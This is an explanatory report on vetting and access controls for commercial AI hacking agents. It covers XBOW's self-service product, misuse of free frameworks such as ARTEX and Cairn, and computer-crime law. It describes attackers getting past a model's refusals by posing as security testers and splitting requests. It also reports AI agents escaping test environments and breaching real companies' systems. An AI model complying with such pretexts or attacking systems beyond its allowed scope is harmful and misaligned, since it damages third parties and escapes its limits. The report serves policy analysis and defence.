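# Customer vetting and access controls for commercial AI hacking tools

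## What are commercial AI hacking tools, and at what points can access be controlled?

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, carried out with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. For decades, companies have bought these tests from human specialists. In the past few years, some vendors have begun selling hacking agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out attacks with little human direction.

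Hacking agents are dual-use, meaning they are useful to attackers as well as defenders. An agent that can break into a bank's website with the bank's permission can also do so without it, and the technical work is nearly the same. Vendors therefore have to decide how much to find out about a buyer, whether to check that the buyer is authorized to attack the system they name, and how much to offer for free.

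### How a hacking agent carries out a test

*Next-Gen Pentesting* (Aubakirova, 2025) describes how human testers usually carry out a penetration test. The testers and the customer first agree on the scope, which is the list of permitted systems, methods and times. The testers then study the target from outside by searching public records, such as domain registrations, and probing it to learn which services and versions it runs. Next they look for flaws and exploit them, often chaining several small mistakes into one route to sensitive data. Finally, they give the customer a report that explains how they got in and how to fix the flaws they used.

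XBOW, a Seattle company, sells an agent that does most of this for web applications. The customer enters a web address and can add login details, source code or design documents. The agent first maps the application. XBOW says that in one engagement the agent found 530 endpoints (addresses where an application accepts requests), when the customer's team had expected 15 to 30. A coordinating program then decides what to test and in what order, and directs thousands of agents that attack in parallel.

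Language models often report flaws that do not exist, so XBOW requires its agent to produce evidence, which ordinary non-AI code then checks (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*). One method is to plant a long random string where no outsider should be able to read it, such as in the server's file system. If the agent returns the string, the break-in is real. Other checks need no cooperation from the target. The customer receives a report containing working exploits, and XBOW can repeat the attack after the repair to confirm that it fails.

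No step in this sequence depends on permission. The agent can run from the open internet without documents or credentials, as an outside attacker would. XBOW's *Run assessment* describes settings in which the customer marks each domain as one the agent may attack, may only visit, or may not touch. The software blocks any domain that is not on the list, and the customer cannot change the list once the test has started. This scope enforcement helps contain an agent that strays, but it does not stop a customer from listing somebody else's website.

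### A test without a scoping call

On 13 November 2025 XBOW (2025) launched Pentest On-Demand, a self-service test "without scoping calls or kickoff meetings". The customer supplied a web address and credentials, pressed launch, and received a report within five business days. The starting price was $6,000 in the original announcement and later fell to $4,000. XBOW said a conventional test takes 35 to 100 days and costs $10,000 to $35,000. Those are a seller's figures for its competition, but its complaint is fair, because a small firm that needs a test report to close a sale may not be able to wait two months for it.

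During a scoping call, someone at the vendor also hears from the buyer what the system is for, and may notice if the explanation doesn't make sense. Without the call, the vendor has to do any checking through the software, the payment or the contract.

XBOW's software mostly checks whether the test will work. *Checking configurations before assessment* lists checks that the target responds, the login succeeds, the server tolerates several sessions at once, and the agent can find the domains that the application uses. The list does not include proof of ownership, though XBOW may ask for it at another stage. Two practical requirements would still hinder someone posing as the target's owner. An impostor needs a working account on the target to test beyond the login page, and may need the target's firewall to let XBOW's traffic through. The account is often easy to get, since many websites let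 anybody open one. A firewall that blocks XBOW, if the target has one, is a more serious obstacle. If it blocks the first request, the test cannot start. If it blocks only later probes, the test can start but is likely to fail partway through and pause. Some other vendors, including Aikido (*Domain Verification*), require customers to prove that they control the domain.

XBOW later put people back into the process. According to XBOW's *Lightspeed quick start*, a guide to the same product under its later name, the sales team sets up the account, the customer accepts a quote before the test begins, and a human tester verifies the findings. On 16 July 2026, XBOW withdrew the product and referred buyers to its sales staff. XBOW gave no reason in its notice, so the withdrawal is not evidence of abuse. By December 2026, XBOW was inviting buyers on its home page to book a demonstration and speak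 to an expert.

The market has kept growing. *Quality Isn't The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports on a survey of 500 security and engineering leaders in the US and UK, 55% of whom said they use AI penetration testing across their organisation's systems. Intruder, the security-testing vendor that ran the survey, has an interest in a high number, and "AI penetration testing" can mean anything from help with the report to a fully autonomous attack. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% of the 26 providers in a study by CREST, an industry body for security testers, use AI beyond experiments. But none of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question on autonomy lets AI carry out testing on its own. CREST asked only about threat-led testing, a demanding kind that imitates particular attackers and is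 common in finance, so its figures do not apply to the cheaper web tests that XBOW sold.

### Four ways to get the capability

A buyer or a criminal can get a hacking agent in four ways, which differ in who can notice and stop misuse. The agent exchanges attack traffic with the target and model traffic with the AI model that directs it. Model traffic consists of instructions, proposed commands and their results.

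| | Who can see what the agent does | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted product | The vendor sees both streams. The model developer sees the model traffic. | The vendor, in the middle of an attack if need be. The model developer can cut off the vendor. |
| Self-hosted product | The customer. The vendor sees only what the software reports back. | The vendor, if the software needs a valid licence to run. The model developer, if the agent calls a hosted model. |
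| Free open-source software | The user. The model developer, if the agent calls a hosted model. | Only the model developer, and only in that case. |
| General AI model with security tools attached | The model developer sees the model traffic. | The model developer, unless the user runs a downloaded model. |

A target that monitors its traffic can see the attack in every case, but usually cannot tell who sent it. Hosted products are a partial exception because their traffic comes from the vendor's own servers. XBOW, for example, gives customers the IP addresses of its servers so that their firewalls can admit the traffic. A victim who traces an attack to one of those addresses knows which vendor to contact.

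Vendors of hosted products use this control as a selling point. Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor* argues that XBOW can restrict its technology to legitimate tests of authorised targets because it is available only as a cloud service. Hosting does let the vendor monitor use and stop it, but the vendor still needs a way to tell which targets are authorised.

A vendor gives up control over access when it releases its tool as open-source software. The small vendor pentest-ai publishes its command-line tool under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the code. If the tool contained a check on targets, a user could delete that check. The vendor's terms govern only its website and cloud features. Strix publishes open-source testing agents and also runs a hosted platform. According to Strix's *Verify a domain*, the platform can check a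 customer's link to a domain through the domain's DNS records or a file on the site. A user who fails that check can still download the free agents.

A general model takes more work to use, because the user has to connect it to scanners and other tools and tell it what to do. The main obstacle is then the model's refusal to help with attacks. Some developers relax this restriction for verified users through trusted-access programmes.

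### Where the three controls sit

In a commercial attack, a model developer supplies the AI model, a vendor builds an agent on it, a customer names a target, and the agent attacks that target.

In customer vetting, also called know-your-customer or KYC, the vendor finds out who a customer is and what they do before giving them access. A model developer can vet the vendor in the same way, one step earlier. Target verification comes between customer and target, and consists of checks that establish whether the customer controls the system or has permission to test it. Limits on free access apply when a user first gets access. A free trial can let someone launch an attack before they have given the vendor a payment card, a company name or any other identifying information.

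Vetting may stop a criminal who hides behind an invented company, but it won't stop a real company that wants to look inside a competitor's systems. Target verification would stop both if the check is hard to fake. It also causes problems for honest consultants, because the systems they test belong to their clients.

The model developer has less control over access than the diagram suggests. XBOW compares models from the leading developers, sends each task to the model that does it best, and switches when the ranking changes. A developer may therefore see only parts of an attack, and those parts may not show whether the target's owner agreed to it. If one developer withdraws its model, the vendor can use another. Most proposals for checks start with the vendor because it is the only party that both deals with the customer and sees the whole attack.

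### Why permission decides whether a test is a crime

Computer-crime law in both the US and the UK depends on authorisation, meaning permission from someone with authority over the system. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from it. The Act covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, including computers outside the US, so in practice it covers almost everything on the internet. A first offence of this kind carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or took information worth more than $5,000. Intentional damage can carry up to ten years.

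The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has a lower threshold. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The offender need not take or damage anything, or even gain access. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Section 3 sets a maximum of ten years for unauthorised acts committed with intent to impair a computer, or with recklessness about whether they will.

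Under these definitions, a penetration test contains nearly every element of the offence. The tester intends to gain access and often does. The only difference is consent. Under section 17 of the UK Act, access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control it or has consent from someone who is. A shop can agree to a test of its own website, but it cannot agree on behalf of the separate company that handles its payments. The US Act has a related concept, "exceeds authorized access", which covers people who have permission to use a computer and use it to obtain information they are not entitled to. The agreed scope of a test can therefore affect whether the tester's access is lawful.

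### What a vendor risks when a customer lies

Suppose a customer names a stranger's website as the target and claims to own it. With a hosted product, the customer starts the attack and the vendor's servers carry it out. The customer is clearly exposed to liability, because the UK Act's definition of an unauthorised act covers a person who causes the act to be done.

The vendor's legal position depends largely on what it knew. For the basic UK offence, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. Recklessness is not enough, according to *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales. The US offence requires intentional access without authorisation. A vendor that believed a plausible lie would be hard to convict of either offence.

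Section 3A of the UK Act applies more directly to vendors. It makes it an offence to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" for computer misuse, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Suspicion alone is not enough. To judge what was likely, prosecutors consider what thought the supplier gave to who would use the tool. The Crown Prosecution Service contrasts a tool supplied to "a closed and vetted list of IT security professionals" with one posted openly. Sale through legitimate channels and wide legitimate use also count in the supplier's favour. Vetting records would help a vendor, but they could hurt one that collected warning signs and sold anyway. It is less clear whether section 3A covers a hosted product, because the customer never receives the program.

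Victims can also sue the violator under the US Act on several grounds, one of which is losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating the break-in counts towards that sum. The same subsection rules out claims for negligent design or manufacture of software. This gives a deceived vendor some protection under the Act, but a victim might still try an ordinary negligence claim.

Vendors deal with the remaining risk by contract. Rapid7, a large security company, requires customers to warrant that they have the system owner's authorisation. The British supplier ITL goes further. Its *Terms and conditions* (2022) require the customer to warrant that it owns the network, promise not to use the software on anyone else's, and indemnify ITL. XBOW's *Terms and Conditions* require lawful use, make the customer responsible for everything done through its accounts, and require it to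 cover third-party claims arising from unauthorised use. XBOW may suspend a customer that it reasonably determines is acting illegally, and it keeps activity logs that it can use to investigate abuse.

An indemnity, which is a promise to pay, is worth little if the customer gave a false name or has no money. The owner of the attacked system did not sign the contract, and the agent may already have broken into the system by the time XBOW suspends the account.

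## What misuse has been seen, and which checks could have stopped it?

In most documented attacks with hacking agents, the attackers downloaded free software, ran it on their own servers and picked targets without needing anyone's approval, so they had no vendor to deceive. Other attackers got a general AI model to help by pretending to be security testers. In a few cases nobody meant any harm, but an agent working on a practice target broke into a stranger's system instead.

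### Villager and HexStrike AI

Security researchers began warning about free hacking agents in 2025. One was Villager, a testing framework that runs on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* reported about 10,000 downloads since July of that year. Researchers at the security company Straiker compared Villager with Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool that criminals had widely adopted, and said that it "dramatically lowers the technical barrier" to complex attacks. The download count doesn't show who downloaded Villager or how they used it, although ITPro's headline attributes the downloads to hackers.

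HexStrike AI, from the same year, lets a general model such as Claude or GPT operate about 150 security tools. Anyone could download its code. The security company Check Point warned in September 2025 that attackers had started using it, according to Penligent's *AI Security Tool "HexStrike AI" Hijacked by Hackers* (2025). iTNews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* links it to attacks on a Citrix network product. Its developer, Mohammad Osama, told iTNews that he wanted to give defenders and testers the speed that attackers were beginning to adopt.

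### ARTEX

ARTEX took this kind of misuse to a much larger scale. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026 (Zorz, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, 2026). The operator names a target and an objective. A planning agent breaks the objective into tasks, worker agents carry them out with ordinary security tools, and the software keeps a shared record of what they find. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), ARTEX works with models from several developers and needs little attention from the operator once a task has begun.

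Autumn-27 built ARTEX for authorised testing, but attackers were using it by August. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) summarises an FBI notice that lists targets in ten sectors, including government, defence, energy and healthcare.

CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a criminal campaign in which an attacker stole data from several financial firms. The attacks ran from late September to early October (Coker, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, 2026). Shinhan Bank reported that its breach affected 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000. CrowdStrike believes, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. The attacker asked an AI assistant for help finding Telegram groups that trade in stolen data, which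 suggests an opportunist more than an established gang with buyers.

State-linked groups adopted ARTEX too. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) covers the attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' IT. Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group tried to get into more than 2,250 tenants (customers' separate areas in Microsoft's cloud) and made 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. Most of the targeting failed. Where it worked, the group sometimes gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting an organisation, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI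 agents* (Greig, 2026).

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a separate China-linked group that ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. In 11 days, the group attacked more than 200 organisations, most of them government and defence bodies. Zorz notes that a human operator still steered the agents at key decisions.

In one case that Microsoft investigated, an ARTEX agent went from searching for a way in to stealing data in five minutes. A vendor that relies on suspending bad customers would be too late to stop an attack this fast if it waited for a complaint or for an employee to read an alert.

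Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. These figures are counts of installations, not attacks, and some of the installations belong to honest users. WorkOS, a software company that an ARTEX agent broke into by accident, now uses ARTEX to test its own systems.

After CrowdStrike published its South Korean findings on 7 October, Autumn-27 denied any involvement and closed the source code. By then the code had been public for ten weeks and had more than 12,000 forks (copies controlled by other GitHub users). Google's threat researchers say that archived copies, translations and rebranded versions still circulate. There is no sign that the closure slowed the attackers. Zorz reports that the cloud-security company Wiz has seen Storm-0940 move on from ConnectWise to other IT and software suppliers.

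The attacks were fast, but they exploited familiar weaknesses. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike argues that these agents do what human hackers would do, but faster and against more targets. In the past, many people who wanted to break into systems lacked the skill. "Now you only need the intent to be successful," Meyers says. If so, access controls matter most for stopping people who could not attack unaided, and the South Korean attacker may have been one of them. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, long before ARTEX existed, and would presumably have continued without it, though more slowly.

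### Cairn

Cairn is a free, general problem-solving program. The user sets a starting point and a goal, and agents work towards the goal, posting what they learn for other agents to read. Its author, who uses the name le1xia0, wrote on X that Cairn "was not designed for hacking attacks". A rule that covered only products sold for penetration testing might therefore miss it.

Operators control Cairn through a web panel, and some left theirs open to anyone who found it. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre (2026) of the security company NorForge identified more than 20 open panels that were probably in malicious use. Their operators all seemed to want money. Snorre saw no obvious state activity, but assumes that state groups know how to secure a panel. Many other open panels seemed to belong to legitimate testers, who were exposing their clients' weaknesses to the internet.

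One Chinese-speaking operator or group was far more active than the rest, and Snorre links it to 14 panels and more than 1,100 attack projects. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, Reuters, 2026) reports that the campaign began on 25 September 2026. By mid-October its AI agents had attacked more than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops in the US, Canada, Australia and Japan, and broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies.

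Reuters independently reviewed the panel data and identified victims including the farm-equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. It could not establish how much data the attacker took. SharkNinja said the affected site held only product-support information, and Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive data.

The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and a successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. NorForge estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI developers charge for. That comes to about $50 per successful break-in, or $4 per site tried. The estimate leaves out servers and the operator's time. For comparison, XBOW charged $4,000 for a single test of a web application.

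Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three attackers who used Cairn for lasting access or financial theft. One hacker whom NorForge watched stole a large set of credit card data, and another tried to get the agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

### Where the attackers got their models

ARTEX and Cairn depend on an external AI model, so a developer that hosts the model could in principle refuse the attacker. In the South Korean case, the attacker's copy of ARTEX mainly used DeepSeek. The attacker ran further sessions with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and with Grok 4.6.

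Those further sessions ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This has made the reporting confusing because users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so finding it on a server doesn't prove that Anthropic's models were used. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) says it is unclear which model powered the attacker's remaining sessions. The same doubt applies to the Cairn campaign, which appeared to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code.

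CrowdStrike also thinks the South Korean attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If so, DeepSeek's direct customer was the reseller, and only the reseller could have identified the user. A developer that vets its direct customers learns nothing about a reseller's users unless it requires the reseller to vet them too.

Attackers can also take over an account that has already passed the checks. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been stealing AI access tokens, which let a thief use a model on the victim's account. Microsoft found that attackers using ARTEX stole keys to AI services along with other secrets, so one break-in may give attackers access to a model they can use in the next. The thief looks like an established customer to the developer until their behaviour reveals the theft.

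Even if every hosted service refused them, attackers could still use models that they can download and run themselves, including many of DeepSeek's.

### Attackers who pose as testers

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. To get round the model's refusals, the attackers claimed to work for a legitimate security firm doing defensive testing and kept individual requests small enough to look harmless.

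Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* quotes Anthropic's finding that the operation "relied overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools". The attackers built their own hacking agent from a general model and free tools, without involving any vendor of hacking agents.

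The false claim was easy to make because the model could not check it. The South Korean attacker may have made the same false claim. CrowdStrike found a document on the attacker's server that instructed the model to conduct penetration testing.

Customer vetting would have forced the espionage group to name its security firm and show some evidence that the firm existed. That might have stopped a careless attacker, but a state can afford to set up a front company, and its hackers can steal a real firm's account. Proof of permission from about thirty organisations would have been much harder to fake. But Claude Code is a general programming tool, and most of its users have no target to verify, so Anthropic would have had to notice that a user was hacking before it could ask for proof.

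Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, too late to stop the group from entering some organisations. It banned accounts over the following ten days as it worked out the extent of the campaign. It also notified affected organisations.

### Agents that attacked the wrong system

On 25 October 2026 an AI agent got into an internal tool at WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies. On 30 October the agent copied records in bulk. An employee then noticed unusually high use of a connected system, and WorkOS took the tool off the public internet. After WorkOS announced the breach on 2 November, a security researcher came forward.

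According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, the researcher was using ARTEX for benchmark tests, which measure how well an agent can hack, when the agent escaped its isolated test environment. An independent forensics firm checked the researcher's records against WorkOS's logs and accepted the explanation. The agent had taken customers' business contact details and account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and support conversations. The researcher assured WorkOS that they had deleted all of the data and shared none of it.

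WorkOS also faulted its own security. The tool should not have been reachable from the internet, its API accepted a weak credential, and nothing limited the rate of requests. WorkOS's monitoring did not detect the agent for five days.

Customer vetting would probably have cleared the researcher, who had a legitimate purpose. Target verification would not have helped either, because the researcher never chose WorkOS as a target. The missing control was a reliable limit on which systems the agent could reach. The threat of prosecution is a weak safeguard, because a researcher who doesn't know that the agent has gone beyond its intended targets may not have committed the basic UK offence.

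Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four similar accidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

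Other developers made the same kind of mistake. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report incidents that Meta and Google confirmed. These companies know their models better than any customer does, so a vendor should expect its customers to make such mistakes too.

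Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that in October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding further unintended actions on real websites. A vendor of hosted tests can't do this because its agent has to reach the customer's system over a network, so the vendor has to let some traffic out and block the rest.

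### Abuse of paid products

Investigators did not report that the attacker in any of these attacks had bought a hosted hacking agent. The nearest case involves Cursor, SpaceX's commercial coding tool. Satter reports that in August 2026 the Israeli company Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor to break into seven organisations. Programmers use Cursor to write software, so a new user would have no reason to name a target or claim permission to attack it.

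A criminal has also used a vendor's software. According to Snorre, Gambit recovered an attacker's server in September 2026 and found that the attacker had used Strix, Cairn and another framework called Hermes. The attacker was probably running Strix's free agents, which aren't covered by the domain check on Strix's hosted platform. In what was apparently the same investigation, Gambit counted 25 breached companies and at least 600,000 stolen credit card records.

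None of these cases involves a hosted hacking agent, but that is weak evidence that customers rarely abuse them. Outside researchers find self-hosted agents because careless operators leave them exposed. CrowdStrike found the South Korean attacker's session histories in open directories. Snorre found the Cairn panels with search engines that index internet-connected machines, and Cisco Talos used one to find more than 700 reachable copies of PentAGI, another AI testing framework. These searches can't show that a customer lied to a vendor about who owns a website. The vendor or the victim might discover the lie, but the vendor would have a commercial reason to settle the matter quietly.

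Another possibility is that criminals mostly avoid hosted products, because free software costs less and a hosted test leaves payment details and activity logs with a company that can pass them to the police. The more likely offenders on hosted products are a company spying on a competitor and a consultant who starts work before the client has signed, and neither would leave an open control panel for researchers to find.

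### What each check could have done

Autumn-27 could have controlled access to ARTEX only by keeping the code private and offering it as a hosted product. Once the code was public, closing the project could not restore that control.

The number of attacks that a private release would have prevented depends on displacement, the share of blocked attackers who carry on with another tool. The server that Gambit recovered suggests this share could be high, since its owner had already used three frameworks. Cisco Talos describes another, Hephaestus, which an operator can install with a single script and control through Telegram. Displacement may be lower among people with little skill, who depend on a tool that is easy to find and use. None of these reports measures displacement.

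The table assumes that whoever provided access had applied the check competently. Scope enforcement is listed only for the accidents, because a malicious user who runs the software can set the scope to include the victim or remove the limit.

| Case | Route of access | Checks that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Villager and HexStrike AI, 2025 | Free download | None, once the code was public. |
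| ARTEX against South Korean financial firms, 2026 | Free download, with DeepSeek probably reached through a reseller | None at the agent. Customer vetting by the reseller might have delayed the attacker, who also had other models. |
| ARTEX in the Storm-0940 and VAPOR PANDA campaigns, 2026 | Free download. VAPOR PANDA used DeepSeek and another commercial model. | None at the agent. Customer vetting by model developers would have had to see through a state's cover. |
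| Cairn against online shops, 2026 | Free download, with DeepSeek and Claude Code | None at the agent. Customer vetting by model developers might have raised the cost. |
| Espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 | Claude Code, under the pretence of security testing | Target verification, if Anthropic had recognised the hacking and asked for proof. Customer vetting, if the group had no convincing front company. |
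| Extortion with Cursor, 2026 | Commercial coding tool | Possibly customer vetting. Target verification is hard to apply to a coding tool. |
| WorkOS breach, October 2026 | Free download of ARTEX by an honest researcher | Scope enforcement. |
| Anthropic's test incidents, July to September 2026 | The developer's own models | Scope enforcement. |

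## Should vendors know who their customers are?

Vetting matters for people who want a hosted product, but it can't stop attackers who download free software, because they don't go through a vendor. A vendor can check who its customers are in several ways, but people can get around each one with a different kind of lie.

### The checks, from weakest to strongest

Most online services ask for an email address and a payment card. In a 2021 US Commerce Department consultation on identity checks for cloud customers, respondents said that providers normally required an email address and a payment method but collected no uniform set of data, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The email address shows that the applicant can receive messages, and the card shows that a bank will pay. Neither shows that the applicant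 is the cardholder, so someone can sign up with a stolen card.

A company registration shows that a legal entity exists, when it was formed and usually who runs it, but not that it does any business or that the applicant works there. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, warns that attackers hide behind networks of shell companies. To counter this, a vendor can ask who ultimately owns the customer. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would require cloud providers to identify anyone who has substantial control over a customer company or owns at least 25% of it. An impostor can also apply in the name of a real firm. A vendor may discover this by finding the firm's phone number independently and calling it.

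A government ID links an account to a person. OpenAI began asking organisations for one in April 2025, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*. Forged documents, stolen identities and people who willingly stand in for the real customer can all defeat this check. It is also hard to do well remotely because, as ITIF points out, staff have to judge documents from around the world in many languages where electronic IDs are not widely available.

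Sanctions screening compares the names of a customer and its owners with government lists of people and organisations that companies may not deal with. It adds little unless the vendor has already confirmed those names, because a false name won't match. It also misses any criminal who isn't on a list, and it can flag an honest person who shares a name with someone who is.

Professional credentials give the vendor more information about what the customer does. A testing certificate or membership of an industry body shows that the holder has training and suggests that they have a career they could lose. The vendor has to confirm with the issuer that the certificate is real and belongs to the applicant. A qualified tester can still attack a system without permission.

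References from past clients or employers show that somebody has trusted the applicant with this kind of work before. Accomplices can vouch for each other, so a reference is useful only if the vendor can independently verify who gave it. Checking references takes time, and newcomers have none.

All of these checks happen before the customer has done anything. Vendors can also review how customers use the product after admission. Warning signs might include a string of unrelated targets, or a bakery that wants to test a bank. In IT Brew's article, Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner argues that account verification "is just not enough" because criminals hijack verified users' credentials, and she recommends monitoring for abnormal access and behaviour. A patient attacker can still behave well for months, or slip one stranger's website into a list of genuine clients. Software also has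 to do much of the reviewing, since an agent can steal data within minutes.

Checks made at sign-up don't protect against accounts that are hijacked later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in stolen cloud credentials, often for dormant accounts. A vendor can reduce this risk by closing idle accounts and asking customers to confirm their identity again before a new test. But identity checks can't show whether a customer, even a genuine one with a clean record, has the right to attack the target.

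### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a vendor and 20 of them are malicious. Suppose also that the vendor's check rejects 80% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones.

The check stops 16 of the 20 attackers. It also turns away 499 of the 9,980 honest applicants, so only about 3% of the people it rejects are attackers. Any check has this problem when attackers are rare, because even a small error rate among thousands of honest applicants means many are wrongly rejected.

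Some of the 16 will carry on with another tool. If three quarters of the 16 do, 12 still attack, and the vendor stops 4 but loses about 125 honest applicants for each attacker stopped. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Attackers caught | Stopped for good | Honest applicants rejected | Honest rejections per attacker stopped for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 16 | 4 | 499 | 125 |
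| Check catches every attacker | 20 | 5 | 499 | 100 |
| Check wrongly rejects 1% instead of 5% | 16 | 4 | 100 | 25 |
| Displacement is 25% instead of 75% | 16 | 12 | 499 | 42 |
| Displacement is 95% instead of 75% | 16 | 0.8 | 499 | 624 |
| 100 malicious applicants instead of 20 | 80 | 20 | 495 | 25 |

The benefit of vetting depends most on displacement. Even a perfect check would stop only one more attacker for good, while cutting displacement from 75% to 25% would triple the number stopped for good. With more malicious applicants, vetting would stop more attackers, but displacement would still cancel the same share of the gain.

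A vendor can't do much about displacement, because it depends on what other tools exist, but it can reduce wrongful rejections. Suppose staff review all 515 rejected applicants again, clear nine in ten of the honest ones and make no mistakes about the attackers. About 50 honest people would still be shut out, or 12 for each attacker stopped for good. For most vendors, this second review would be a better use of money than trying to raise the catch rate from 80% to 90%.

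The two kinds of error also do different amounts of harm. An honest applicant who is refused may lose a week finding another product, while the most active Cairn operator broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Refusing 125 honest applicants for each attacker stopped for good may be justified if that attacker would have done as much damage as the Cairn operator, but not if the attacker would have made one clumsy attempt on a well-defended site.

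Estimates of the cost per check differ widely. The Commerce Department estimated 20 minutes and $39 for each cloud customer. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association for hosting and cloud companies, called this far too low. It cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each customer review.

At $39 each, checking all 10,000 applicants would cost $390,000, or nearly $100,000 per attacker stopped for good. Each check would still cost only about 1% of the $4,000 that XBOW charged for a single test. At the banks' rates, a check would cost between an eighth of the test's price and slightly more than its full price, and a month's wait would remove the advantage of a test that takes five days. A vendor of hacking agents needs to know less about a customer than a bank does, so its costs should be closer to the lower figure. It could also limit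 the expensive checks to the few hundred applicants who look doubtful.

### What supporters expect

Some hope that criminals will avoid a service that records who they are. The Commerce Department's plan for cloud customers relied partly on this idea, according to The CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure*. NSTAC, a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security, rejected it, concluding in 2023 that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse of US infrastructure. ITIF argues that the people a government most wants to find are also the most likely to evade the check.

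This objection is convincing for state-backed groups and experienced criminals. It is much weaker for a firm that spies on a competitor or a consultant who starts work without permission, since both have real names and businesses to protect. The worked example leaves out any benefit from deterrence, because people who are deterred never apply. Some of them will use another tool instead, so displacement reduces this benefit too.

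Verifying customers' identities also helps investigators trace an attack after it happens. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the cloud proposal, complained that foreign resellers may not record who their customers are. Investigators who serve a legal demand on such a reseller may learn nothing. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* gives a similar reason for OpenAI's ID check. When a harmful request gets past a model's safeguards, the developer may want to connect it to a real person. A hosted vendor's activity logs already record what an agent did, and a verified name would help show who ordered it. But if the attacker used a stolen identity, the name will lead investigators to another victim.

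Identity checks also help vendors keep banned customers out. An attacker who needs only a new email address can come back within minutes. The Bureau of Industry and Security says attackers move quickly to replacement servers after an attack, which makes them harder to track. Limiting how often one ID can be used, as OpenAI does, slows a banned customer's return. Such limits work less well across vendors, because a customer banned by one can apply to another unless the two share information.

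The vendor's own liability is the most self-interested argument for vetting, and it depends least on whether rejected attackers can find another tool. Even if they all do, good vetting records can help the vendor's legal defence. A vendor of a hosted product therefore has reason to refuse a suspicious customer who could go elsewhere.

### Objections to vetting

The most serious objection to vetting is that attackers can get free substitutes. Zorz writes that attackers had long repurposed legitimate testing tools, and that the same happened to ARTEX much faster. If attackers can simply download a capable agent, vetting by vendors may inconvenience thousands of customers and stop almost nobody. No one has measured how often attackers who are denied one hacking agent switch to another, so this objection could be right.

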